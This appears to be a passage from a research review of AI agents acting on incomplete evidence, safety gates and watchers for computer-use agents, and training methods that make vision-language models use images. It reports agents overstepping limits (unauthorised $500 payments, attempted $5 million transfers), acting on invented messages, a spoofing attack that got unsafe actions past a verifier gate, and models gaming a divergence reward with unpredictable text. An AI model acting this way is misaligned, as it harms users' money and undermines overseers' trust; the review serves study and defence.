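Each model also ran in a second, shared agent framework. Across the ten combinations of model and framework, agents acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of their attempts. When they acted with all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93.2% of the time, and the tenth succeeded 83.3% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, acting too early accounts for almost every failure. The success rates with full evidence may slightly overstate the agents' ability, since agents may gather all the evidence more often in easy cases.

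The agents were much better at judging a proposed action than at completing the whole task. Given all the evidence and a proposed action for 100 of these cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 recognised the action as justified 95–99% of the time. When they had to investigate and act for themselves, they completed 28–52% of the same cases. Part of that gap comes from having to work out the action. In a separate comparison that supplied the proposed action in both conditions, most gaps were between 5 and 13 points.

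An agent that skips a check in these cases may still do the right thing, because the refund really is due. Lin and colleagues therefore made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and reran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models acted less often, but still did so in 47–54% of the cases. In 65 of those 66 runs, the model called the tool that should have returned the record, although this count doesn't show whether it did so before acting.

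Warning the models that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Unexpectedly, the models acted much less often when the requester falsely claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. They acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, possibly because the claim drew attention to the missing record.

Agents also stopped too soon. In another 175 cases, the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing. In 22–63% of these, depending on the combination, the agent did nothing without finishing its investigation. That does no harm here, but an agent that stops before finding the reason to stop would also refuse requests it should carry out.

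### Missing tools and conflicting records

Sometimes an agent can't make a necessary check, and has to notice that it can't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is an ordinary request. The other is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to act, such as the removal of a tool the task needs. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

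The researchers also did an analysis that counted only pairs where a model had completed the ordinary version, to separate restraint from lack of ability. When the change was a missing tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back in every such pair. GPT-5.5 did so in 78%, GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5.1 in 46%. Small differences mean little because the category has at most 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once. An agent also failed if it stopped without telling the user about the problem, so some failures did no harm.

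Other actions would have done real damage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent unauthorised payments of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of change. The hardest was conflicting evidence, as when a file's properties give its version as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025. Even the best model on this kind, Claude Opus 4.7, held back in only 52.5% of the pairs whose ordinary version it had completed. A missing tool is hard to overlook because the agent can't take the next step without it, whereas an agent can finish a task without noticing that two records disagree.

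In three of the eight categories, the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output. In 74% of the failures in those categories, the agent received that output and carried on, and in 23% it never uncovered the problem. The models were also no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report. They held back in 57.2% of tasks that would change something and 58.6% of those that asked for a report, counting only pairs whose ordinary version they had completed.

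All these payments, posts and deletions took place in test environments built to expose failures, so they show what agents can do but don't measure how often users suffer such losses. Agents also act on invented observations in actual use. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, reset a counter at Anthropic because of a message nobody had sent, though that was a far smaller mistake.

### Separate evidence for each claim

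In multi-step web tasks, agents seldom recovered from a wrong first click, and some payments cannot be reversed, so a check before acting is worth some delay. The consistency gate for computer-use agents checks only whether the pixels show the element the agent wants to click. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to every claim an action depends on, in a design they call evidence-carrying agents.

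A claim is "action-critical" if changing it from true to false, with the user's instruction and the rules held fixed, would change whether the correct decision is to allow the action, ask the user or block it. Claims about an email's recipient are action-critical, but claims about a web page's background colour rarely are.

Each type of action has a list of such claims, called a schema. For a click at position $(x,y)$ on an element labelled $\ell$, it is

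$$G_{\text{click}}(x,y,\ell)=\{\text{ui\_element}(\ell,x,y),\ \text{task\_match}(\ell),\ \text{safe\_source}(\ell)\}$$

In words, an element with that label must exist at that position, fit the user's task, and come from a source the system trusts. Sending an email requires a trusted recipient, a message that reflects what the user asked for, and permission to send any attachment.

When the model proposes an action, separate programs called verifiers look for evidence. One reads the page's element tree, one recognises text in the screenshot, and one reads the accessibility tree. Each can issue a certificate, which records what it found, where and when it found it, with what confidence, and how far the system should trust the source. A fixed set of rules, called the gate, then checks the certificates against the list of claims and allows the action only if every claim has an adequate certificate.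 If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate asks the user. If evidence contradicts the action, or a required source is missing, it blocks the action.

The model's own statements never count as evidence. If the schema for a bank transfer had required the amount and the account to come from the user, GPT-4.1's assumption could not have met that condition, however confidently the model stated it, and the check would have blocked the $2,350 transfer. Someone would first have to write that schema, because the five that Zhang and colleagues tested cover only clicking, typing, opening a link, sending a message and extracting data.

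#### What the bound proves

The design comes with an upper limit on the probability that an unsupported claim turns a refusal, or a question to the user, into permission to act:

$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}]\le s+b+\sum_{c\in U}f_c$$

Here $s$ is the largest probability that the action's schema omits a claim that matters, and $b$ is the largest probability that a software fault lets the action bypass the gate. $U$ is the set of listed claims that lack support, and $f_c$ is the largest probability that the system accepts a false certificate for claim $c$.

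The proof assumes that the schema is complete and that nothing bypasses the gate. The gate can then allow the action only after accepting at least one false certificate, and the probability of at least one such error is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual errors.

In an invented example, an action has two unsupported claims, each with a 1% chance of getting a false certificate. If the schema has a 2% chance of omitting something important and the chance of a bypass is 0.1%, the limit is 4.1%. The formula is useful because developers can measure and reduce each of these probabilities separately, though it doesn't guarantee that any of them is small.

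The schema may be the hardest part to get right. When GPT-5.4 drafted schemas for 12 new tools, it exactly reproduced only 46% of the 50 conditions experts had listed, or 88% under looser matching. Automated repair and a final expert review, which took less than a minute per tool, brought the match to 100%. The 100% figure assumes that the experts' list was complete.

#### Results and refusals

In 200 constructed tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and let all 60 legitimate tasks finish. In a live browser, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 legitimate ones. It referred the other five to the user because it couldn't verify the website. Interrupting one in seven legitimate actions might be acceptable for payments, but it would be tiresome for ordinary browsing. Although the gate missed no unsafe actions, the results are compatible with true failure rates of up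 to 2.7% in the constructed tasks and 4.3% in the live browser.

In a further 600 tasks, removing either text recognition or the accessibility tree cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 66.7%, because every task that needed the removed source failed. Zhang and colleagues also report 117 cases in which replacing ideal certificates with ones from real software turned an approval into a block. They attribute these cases to two different runs, so the figure doesn't give a refusal rate.

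In an audit of 1,103 unsupported claims that an action depended on, 547 led to an unsafe action when a safety prompt was the only protection, and none did with the gate. Using GPT-5.4 as a safety judge was worse than the prompt, allowing 99% of unsafe actions. The most effective version of the judge still allowed 79% of unsafe actions and blocked 29% of legitimate ones. The comparison with the gate is somewhat uneven, because the gate received labels marking which sources to trust, while the judge had to infer this from the text.

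Such a gate would do little about most of the failures in BLIND-ACT. In the task about confidential files, the user asked for the insecure permissions and the files exist, so every certificate could be valid. Checking evidence addresses the second pattern, assumptions under ambiguity, but the other two require judging whether the action is a good idea.

### When the screen changes before the click

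A certificate can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. Su and colleagues built NightWatch to deal with this. It adds a small watcher model, with 0.8 billion parameters, that follows the screen while the main agent reasons. The watcher answers a fixed set of 16 general questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the page is still loading, and whether the element the agent wants is still there. Fixed thresholds turn its answers into three kinds of intervention:

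- If a dialog, an error or a new page appears while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch stops the reasoning and restarts it from the current screen.
- If the target has gone when the agent is about to act, NightWatch discards the action.
- After an action, NightWatch takes the next screenshot once the screen has settled, instead of after a fixed wait.

In a colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The watcher estimated a 0.97 probability that the target was no longer there, and NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square. The agent then looked again and solved the task.

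On 100 ordinary desktop tasks with the hosted model MiMo-V2.6-Flash, stale actions fell from 17.4% of steps without NightWatch to 8.3% with it. That is a drop of about two and a half stale actions per task, based on step counts inferred from the timing figures. NightWatch discarded only 0.03 actions and interrupted reasoning 0.48 times per task, so most of the drop must come from better-timed screenshots. The completion rate hardly changed (66.3% without NightWatch and 68.0% with it), and the average task took 8% less time.

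Discarding actions matters more when the screen keeps changing. On 49 dynamic web tasks, such as live dashboards and games, NightWatch discarded an action on about 6% of steps. When it could not discard actions, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. With all three interventions, the same agent completed 44.2% of the tasks, compared with 39.5% without NightWatch. A smaller agent, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 34.7% with or without NightWatch.

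A check can also be too sensitive. One alternative, which compared the pixels around the target just before each click, lowered MiMo's success on the dynamic tasks to 33.3%. It couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong.

The study measured timing and task success, not safety. Asking only whether the target is still there might also fail to reveal that another program has just turned on a backup switch, since the switch hasn't moved. On screens that change faster than the agent can reason, restarting from a new observation doesn't help, because that observation is out of date by the time the next action is ready.

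### Relying on a screen that may be deceptive

An agent that relies more on what it sees is also more exposed to false or manipulative content on the screen. Prior knowledge gives some protection, since information about the user's bank can help an agent detect a page that imitates the bank's site. An agent trained or told always to treat the screen as correct would lose that protection. NightWatch has a similar weakness, because a new dialog restarts the agent's reasoning with that dialog in view, whether or not it is genuine.

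Zhang and colleagues' certificates reduce the conflict by separating what is on the screen from what the agent may do about it. Suppose a page contains the words "Pay Vendor A". The text verifier can certify with 93% confidence that the words are there and label them as untrusted visual content. The agent should then believe that the page contains the words, without treating them as permission to pay anyone.

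When a claim depends on where something came from, the gate accepts it only if at least one verifier identifies a trusted source and none identifies an untrusted one. Content on a page can therefore give the agent a reason to stop but can't authorise an action by itself. This would also suit the file with the death threat, whose contents should be enough to stop the agent from posting it. However, one doubtful element on a harmless page can also hold up legitimate work.

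Using several verifiers helps most when their errors are independent. If two verifiers each independently accept a false claim 5% of the time, both will accept it only 0.25% of the time. But whoever controls a web page controls both its appearance and its code, so the errors may occur together, which attackers can exploit. When the researchers falsified two sources at once, without the protections they had added for each, the gate allowed all 100 unsafe actions. The design therefore also relies on things the page can't alter, which are the user's instruction, the browser's own record of which site it is on, and lists of approved sites stored elsewhere.

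Even with honest verifiers, a certificate confirms only that something appears in a certain place and came from a certain source. If a genuine shop displays the wrong price, the text verifier will read it correctly and the source is trustworthy, so the purchase can go through. The agent would need a second source, such as the order confirmation, or a user who knows what the item should cost to catch the error.

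## Training objectives that make outputs depend on the image

When a model is asked during training for the colour of a banana in an ordinary photograph, it can answer "yellow" by examining the picture or just by recalling what colour bananas are. An outcome-only reward, which scores only the final answer, is the same in both cases.

Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program gives each response a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

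$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the words of a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If three of five responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. A lucky guess gets the same +0.82 as an answer based on careful examination of the image, and that advantage applies to every word in the response, including any description of things that aren't in the image. If all five are correct, as they probably would be for an ordinary banana, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

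Outcome-only rewards can still teach a model to use the image when guessing seldom works. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on V\*, the test of fine visual detail, from 60.7% to 80.1%. Much of the training data consisted of similar questions. Outcome-only rewards are least effective where the prior usually gives the right answer, because using the image then earns little extra reward.

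### Two forerunners

Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how a model picks each word and leaves its weights alone, as activation steering and worked examples in the prompt do. The model predicts the next word from the real image $I$ and again from a distorted copy $I'$. The method then subtracts part of the second prediction from the first:

$$\text{score}(y)=(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y\mid I)-\alpha\,\ell(y\mid I')$$

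Here $\ell$ is the model's logit for the word $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. In an invented example with $\alpha=1$, the picture shows a blue banana. "Yellow" has a logit of 3.0 with both the picture and the distorted copy, while "blue" has 2.5 with the picture and 0.5 with the copy. The model would normally say "yellow", but after the subtraction "yellow" scores 3.0 and "blue" scores 4.5, so it says "blue". The method needs an extra prediction for every word, and it strengthens whatever the image contributed, including a misreading.

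Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of examples, one preferred and one rejected. The pair is usually two answers to the same question about the same image, and a model can sometimes tell which answer is better from the text alone. Image-DPO, from *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the question and answer fixed and varies the image. It trains the model to assign the answer a higher probability with the original image than with a corrupted version, made by blurring the image, pixelating it or editing its content. However, some corrupted images may support the answer almost as well as the originals. For example, a slightly blurred picture of a blue and yellow train still shows its colours.

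Luo and colleagues also built a counterfactual test, ViLP, with 300 questions and three generated images for each. One question states that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asks for the shape of the ball in the image, which may be a cube or a ring. People scored 98% and GPT-4o 66.17%. Image-DPO outperformed other self-improvement methods on this test. The researchers trained LLaVA-v1.5 and Cambrian, two open models that newer ones have since replaced.

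### Rewarding a difference between the full and the masked image

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, July 2025) examined by hand 200 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-VL-3B still gave after GRPO training. It attributed 67% of them to perception errors, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. Its categories don't separate details the model failed to perceive from details it perceived but answered against.

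Their method, PAPO, adds a comparison to each training step:

1. The model writes a response while it has the full image.
2. A program divides the image into small squares and blacks out about 60% of them at random.
3. The model goes through the same response again with the masked image and calculates how likely each word would have been.
4. Training rewards a large difference between the two sets of predictions, in addition to a correct final answer.

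PAPO measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with the full image. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.5 with the masked image, the divergence is

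$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx0.193$$

If masking changes the probabilities only to 0.78 and 0.22, the divergence is about 0.001. Hiding the squares makes almost no difference, so the model may be relying on the question or its prior. PAPO would reward the first pattern far more than the second.

With GRPO, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 58.8% to 61.7% across nine scores from eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, geometry and logic. About 60% of that gain came from one benchmark, in which models count objects in computer-generated scenes. Accuracy on it rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The task requires looking at the image, but the scenes have no familiar number of objects, so the improvement is little evidence of whether the model can resist a strong prior.

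The researchers also looked at 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the image. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly and made a different kind of error on another 25%. To check whether the training had made models rely on images indiscriminately, the researchers added random-noise images to text-only questions. The 7-billion-parameter PAPO model scored 50.6%, almost the same as the GRPO model's 50.8%.

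### How a model can inflate the reward

The KL divergence has no upper limit, and a model can increase it without reading the image any better. In the example above, suppose training leaves the word's probability at 0.8 with the full image but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.0001 with the masked image. The divergence rises from 0.193 to 6.87, and it keeps rising as the masked-image probability approaches zero.

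Wang and colleagues found that putting too much weight on this term eventually makes the model collapse. Doubling the weight from 0.02 to 0.04 cut the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 49.9% to 34.4%. Without a safeguard, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02. It started inserting unrelated words into its reasoning, and the divergence varied about eight times as much from word to word as in a model trained with GRPO alone. The researchers conclude that it had learned to raise the divergence by writing unpredictable text. Blacking out the whole image made the collapse come sooner.

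As the collapse developed, the entropy of the model's predictions rose with both images. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For two words it is 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.056 at 0.99 and 0.01. PAPO therefore adds a penalty for high entropy, $H$, under both conditions:

$$J=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mask}})-\eta_1H(\pi)-\eta_2H(\pi_{\text{mask}})$$

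$J$ is the quantity that training increases, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ are the model's predictions with the full and masked image, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights. The entropy terms now cancel what a model gains on the divergence by writing unpredictable text. Using both penalties prevented the collapse of the 7-billion-parameter model. Penalising only the predictions from the masked image delayed the collapse. Penalising only those from the full image prevented it, but average accuracy was 61.1%, half a point lower than with both penalties. At a weight of 0.04, even using both penalties did not prevent the collapse.

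The penalty on masked predictions pushes the model to be confident when most of the image is missing, which is when it should be unsure. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, models confidently described images that nobody had attached. A similar test would show whether this effect of the penalty matters, but Wang and colleagues did not run one.

Collapse also explains the paper's largest reported gain. PAPO beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the original model, by 17.5% in relative terms, but the DAPO model had collapsed. With an entropy penalty of its own, DAPO averaged 62.3%, compared with 63.2% for PAPO.

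### Choosing which words should depend on the image

Only some of the words in a response depend on the image. "The base is 10 cm" has to be read from it, while "the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees" is true of any triangle. PAPO applies its divergence term equally to both, even in responses that end in a wrong answer. Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) object in *CPPO* that applying the term to wrong responses can reinforce a misreading, because a wrong description may also depend heavily on the image.

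CPPO selects the half of the words whose entropy rises most when a program damages the image. It considers only responses with an above-average reward, then compares each selected word's probabilities under two kinds of edit. A damaging edit hides 80% of the image or crops away 70% of it. A harmless edit changes the colours, adds slight noise or rotates the image a little. Predictions should change after the first kind of edit and stay the same after the second:

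$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{-D_{+}/\tau}}{e^{-D_{+}/\tau}+e^{-D_{-}/\tau}}$$

$D_{+}$ and $D_{-}$ are the KL divergences after the harmless and damaging edits, $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and training lowers the loss $L$. With $\tau=1$ and the earlier values of $D_{+}=0.001$ and $D_{-}=0.193$, the loss is 0.60. Raising $D_{-}$ to 6.87 lowers the loss to about 0.001. The loss cannot fall below zero, so raising $D_{-}$ further would barely reduce it.

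The researchers checked that the edits worked as intended. Harmless edits lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 42.1% to about 41%, and damaging ones lowered it to about 27%. In a smaller experiment, applying the loss to every word instead of the selected half lowered accuracy from 38.6% to 36.2%. The filter on responses checks only the final answer, so a response with a false description can still pass if it guesses the answer correctly.

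PGPO takes a different approach and adds no reward for depending on the image. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, measure how much each word's prediction changes when they remove the image, then use that measurement to divide up the ordinary advantage. They rescale each word's dependence to a score $I_t$ between 0 and 1 and convert it to a weight:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}I_t/0.4 & \text{if } I_t<0.4\\[2pt]1+2\,\dfrac{I_t-0.4}{0.6} & \text{if } I_t\ge0.4\end{cases}$$

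The last step rescales the weights to average 1. For three words with scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, the weights are 0, 1 and 3 before rescaling and 0, 0.75 and 2.25 after. The word that depends most on the image gets most of the credit for a right answer or blame for a wrong one.

Giving less weight to words that don't need the image helped more than giving more weight to words that do. On the mathematics benchmark MathVerse, the first change alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 58.8% to 60.3%, the second alone raised it to 59.0%, and both together raised it to 62.1%. However, the result is sensitive to the settings, and raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 56.1%, which is lower than training without PGPO achieved.

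*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses image dependence to decide which attempts to finish. The model first writes ten descriptions of an image. The researchers then estimate each description's mutual information with the image, a measure of how much the image helps to predict the words, by comparing the log-probability of the words with and without the image. The model completes two full responses from each of the six descriptions with the highest estimates.

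Each of the ten descriptions receives a reward based on this score, while the reward for each full response depends on its final answer. Raising the score above 0.5, where the image makes the words about 1.65 times as likely, doesn't increase the reward. Selecting descriptions at random lowered average accuracy from 70.2% to 68.7%, which suggests that the score identifies useful descriptions.

### Checking whether the description is true

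A process reward model scores the steps of a response as well as its result. Min and colleagues built one for perception, called Perceval. It compares each claim a response makes about the image with the image itself and lists the false ones. It can therefore flag "the truck is on the left" when the truck is on the right, even if those words depend strongly on the image.

Training then lowers the advantage of the words in each false claim by 10% of its absolute value. In the earlier group of five responses, a false claim in a correct response would get +0.73 instead of +0.82, and one in a wrong response would get −1.35 instead of −1.22. A correct guess based on an invented detail therefore still gets most of its reward. Raising the penalty to 30% cut V\* accuracy from 83.3% to 78.5%, below the 80.1% of GRPO alone. The researchers think the larger penalty punished harmless words inside the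 flagged claims too heavily.

Perceval can also check responses after training. When it finds a false claim, the system cuts the response just before that claim and has the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the smaller model's V\* accuracy to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common of 16 answers.

Perceval may miss the same details as the model it checks, because it is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL model that learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements. The share of responses it flagged fell during training and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that the model being trained was not learning to produce errors that Perceval misses, but only an independent check of the model's claims could confirm that.

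Scoring the description as a whole takes less work. *Perception Before Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first rewards the model for descriptions that match the image, as judged by a version of CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture. It also rewards descriptions for including more of the keywords from a stronger model's description. This stage uses only questions that the model answered correctly in all eight attempts, and a second stage rewards correct answers to harder questions. Using easy questions avoids penalizing a good description for a later reasoning mistake, but the model may be able to answer many of them from its prior expectations.

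### How large the gains are

The table shows average accuracy before and after each method. The rows use different benchmarks and comparison methods, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The Perceval row averages its eight benchmark scores.

| Method | Benchmarks | Compared with | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Eight, mainly mathematics, geometry and logic | GRPO | 47.9% → 49.9% | 58.8% → 61.7% |
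| CPPO | Seven, mainly mathematics and logic | PAPO | 38.1% → 40.0% | 46.8% → 48.2% |
| PGPO | Seven, including geometry, logic and MMMU-Pro | DAPO | 43.8% → 46.0% | 52.7% → 54.7% |
| MIRL | Six, in mathematics, science and general vision | DAPO, 12 responses per question | not tested | 69.2% → 70.2% |
| Perceval | Eight, including visual search, charts and mathematics | GRPO | 58.2% → 59.8% | 62.6% → 63.7% |

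Most gains are between one and three points. PGPO's headline figure of 18.7% is much larger because it is measured against the original model, so it includes everything that reinforcement learning added. Compared with PAPO, PGPO gained 0.8 points on the smaller model and 1.1 on the larger. MIRL's 70.2% was only slightly higher than the 69.8% that DAPO reached with 16 complete responses per question, so MIRL's main benefit is that it takes less compute to train.

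Perceval's gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points on V\* are less clear than they look, because they amount to six and four more correct answers out of 191. Perceval also lowered the larger model's score on ChartQA, a chart-reading test, from 85.2% to 84.4%.

Some of these gains may come from more varied or more stable training, with little change in how the model weighs an image against its prior. NoisyRollout, which adds responses the model wrote from distorted images but no perception term, scored 47.7% in CPPO's comparison, half a point below CPPO. Longer training doesn't explain the gains. CPPO takes 39% more time than GRPO, but on the four benchmarks that Rezaei and colleagues compared, GRPO still scored a point lower than CPPO when trained for twice as long. PAPO, CPPO, PGPO and MIRL used the same training set, ViRL39K, and mostly the same family of models, so the evidence is less varied than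 you'd expect from the number of papers.

### Why reasoning improves faster than perception

A model can earn a reward through a lucky guess without looking carefully at the image, or read the image correctly but earn nothing because it reasons badly. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) measured how this affects learning.

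The researchers used pictures of Sudoku grids and of graphs, which are networks of connected points. In the graph puzzles, the model had to colour the points so that no two connected points matched. The model first wrote out what the picture contained, then solved the puzzle. Perception counted as correct only if the transcription was exact. To measure reasoning separately, the researchers gave the model a perfect transcription and checked whether it could solve the puzzle.

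Training on worked solutions raised reasoning accuracy on Sudoku by 43.6 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 44.8 for InternVL3.5-2B, but raised perception accuracy by only 9.8 and 0.2 points. The transcription of the puzzle made up 2.5% of the words in the Sudoku solutions, so it had little influence on training. Giving the transcription more weight raised the share of puzzles solved from start to finish by 10 to 13.8 points across the two models and two tasks. Setting the weight automatically worked better, with gains of up to 18.2 points.

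Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning more than perception, but for a different reason. The outcome reward correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00 across the four combinations of model and task) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43). After standard training, Qwen3-VL-2B solved 31% of the graph puzzles when given a perfect transcription, so reading the image correctly would usually have earned no reward.

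Giving the transcription more weight had worked with solved examples, but it made reinforcement learning worse. On the graph task, success fell from 18.8% to between 13.2% and 17.8%. This does not necessarily contradict PGPO, which also gives some words more weight during reinforcement learning, because PGPO picks out individual words wherever they occur and was tested on larger models and different tasks.

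Directly rewarding correct transcriptions worked better. With the best weight for each setting, it raised success by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four settings and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth.

Outside such puzzles, perfect transcriptions are usually unavailable for comparison, so Wu and colleagues tested substitutes. CLIP scores had a correlation of about zero with correct perception on the graphs and at most 0.08 on Sudoku. For judgements by Gemini 3 Flash, the correlation was about 0.96 on the graphs and between 0.72 and 0.75 on Sudoku. The CLIP result is a poor one for the kind of reward that Chen and colleagues used, but CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and a list of graph connections is very different from a caption. Chen and colleagues also used a keyword reward, which may catch details that CLIP misses.

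The puzzles separate perception from reasoning cleanly, but they have no familiar answer that conflicts with the picture. They show why a model may learn to read images poorly, so they don't explain why it would give an answer that contradicts an image it has read correctly.

### Depending on an image and reading it correctly

Image-DPO is the only one of these methods with a reported test on images made to contradict a prior. The main results for PAPO, CPPO, PGPO, MIRL and Perceval come from ordinary benchmarks. Rezaei and colleagues present CPPO as a method for agents that act on what they see, but tested it on the same kinds of mathematics and reasoning questions, without screens or actions.

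HallusionBench is the closest thing to a counterfactual test of the later methods. Its questions target visual illusions and errors driven by language, and Wu and colleagues used it to check whether their remedies carry over to real images. Adding a perception reward to reinforcement learning raised scores on two other benchmarks by about one point each but left the HallusionBench score unchanged at 63.6%. Rebalancing the training on worked solutions raised the HallusionBench score from 61.2% to 64.5%.

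An ordinary benchmark can't show whether a model's outputs depend on the image, because a model may depend on an image and still misread it. Suppose the picture shows a blue banana, and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.8 with the full image and 0.5 with the masked one. The divergence is again 0.193, the same as for "blue", because the formula doesn't include the right answer. PAPO relies on the outcome reward to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

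Outputs that depend more on the image tend to be more accurate. Ye and colleagues found that in captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, words for objects in the picture depended more on the image than words for invented objects. Zhang and colleagues grouped responses by how much their descriptions depended on the image, and on all six benchmarks, accuracy rose with dependence. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 32% in the lowest group to 80% in the highest.

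Making a model's outputs depend more on the image doesn't reliably make them more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues put all the weight on the mutual-information reward, the model's dependence on images rose fastest, but its average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 70.2% when that reward had a weight of 0.1.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without one of these objectives, then ask both versions to count the legs in pictures of ordinary dogs and pictures edited to show dogs with five legs. If the objective works as intended, the version trained with it should answer "five" more often and "four" less often for the edited pictures, and be at least as accurate on the ordinary ones. If it instead replaces "four" with "three" and "six", its answers depend more on the image but are still wrong.

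## Training agents to use what screens and tools return

An agent that takes twenty steps often gets a single reward at the end. GRPO turns that reward into one advantage and applies it to everything the agent wrote. Suppose two attempts at the backup task both succeed, but in one the agent saw that the switch was on and left it alone, while in the other it deleted the files without checking the switch. Both attempts get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one in which the agent checked.

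Tool calls raise the same problem. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that training makes a request for a crop more likely whenever the final answer is right, even if the crop made no difference. If a misleading crop leads to a wrong answer, training also makes the sound reasoning that came before the crop less likely.

### Does an outcome-only reward produce ignored tool calls?

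Wang and colleagues, who replaced models' crops with irrelevant ones, suspect that so many models request a crop and then ignore it because training rewards only the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used the crop or had already settled on the answer, and extra calls in a successful attempt aren't penalized. If simply calling the tool makes a model more confident in the right answer, training will reinforce the call whatever the crop shows.

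This is still a hypothesis, because the tested models differ in training data, architecture and tools as well as in reward. Testing it would take two training runs with the same starting model, questions and tool, one rewarding only the final answer and the other also rewarding useful tool calls. Further pairs of runs could vary only how training divides the credit, or only whether the model has the tool during training. The researchers would then have to replace the crops each trained model receives and compare how much the models' answers change.

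Two studies come close to such a comparison, and in both, the model trained on answers alone largely stopped using the tool. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of one model from the same starting point, and the version rewarded only for accuracy shifted towards reasoning in text. In *From Illusion to Intention*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that zooming rose briefly and then almost disappeared. Early zooms often landed on the wrong part of the picture and misled the model, so it earned more reward by answering without them.

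Models that call tools but ignore the results are easier to explain if training rewards the calls themselves as well as correct answers. *From Illusion to Intention* reports that when a model was rewarded just for zooming, it zoomed more often but no more accurately, and its answers often got worse. Hou and colleagues cite DeepEyes, the model whose answers hardly depended on its crops, as an example of training with a bonus for tool use. The matched runs should therefore include one with such a bonus. Otherwise, a test of outcome-only reward might produce a model that makes no calls, which would do little to explain why other models ignore their tools' results.

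### Paying for relevant crops

Hou and colleagues first measured how often models crop the part of an image relevant to the question. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object or content that the question mentioned. An attempt counted as faithful if at least one crop did. On V\*, 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's came from faithful attempts.

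CodeV, their own model, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and writes short programs that crop or otherwise process the image. Its training reward has two parts:

$$R=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ scores the final answer, $r_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool calls, and the weight $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ is smaller than $\lambda_{\text{acc}}$. A second model judges whether each result gives useful evidence for the question. It receives the question and the result but not CodeV's reasoning, so CodeV can't get the reward by describing a bad crop persuasively. Very large or cluttered crops usually fail, and obvious misuse of the tool gets a negative score. On tasks that need no visual search, a call normally gets no reward.

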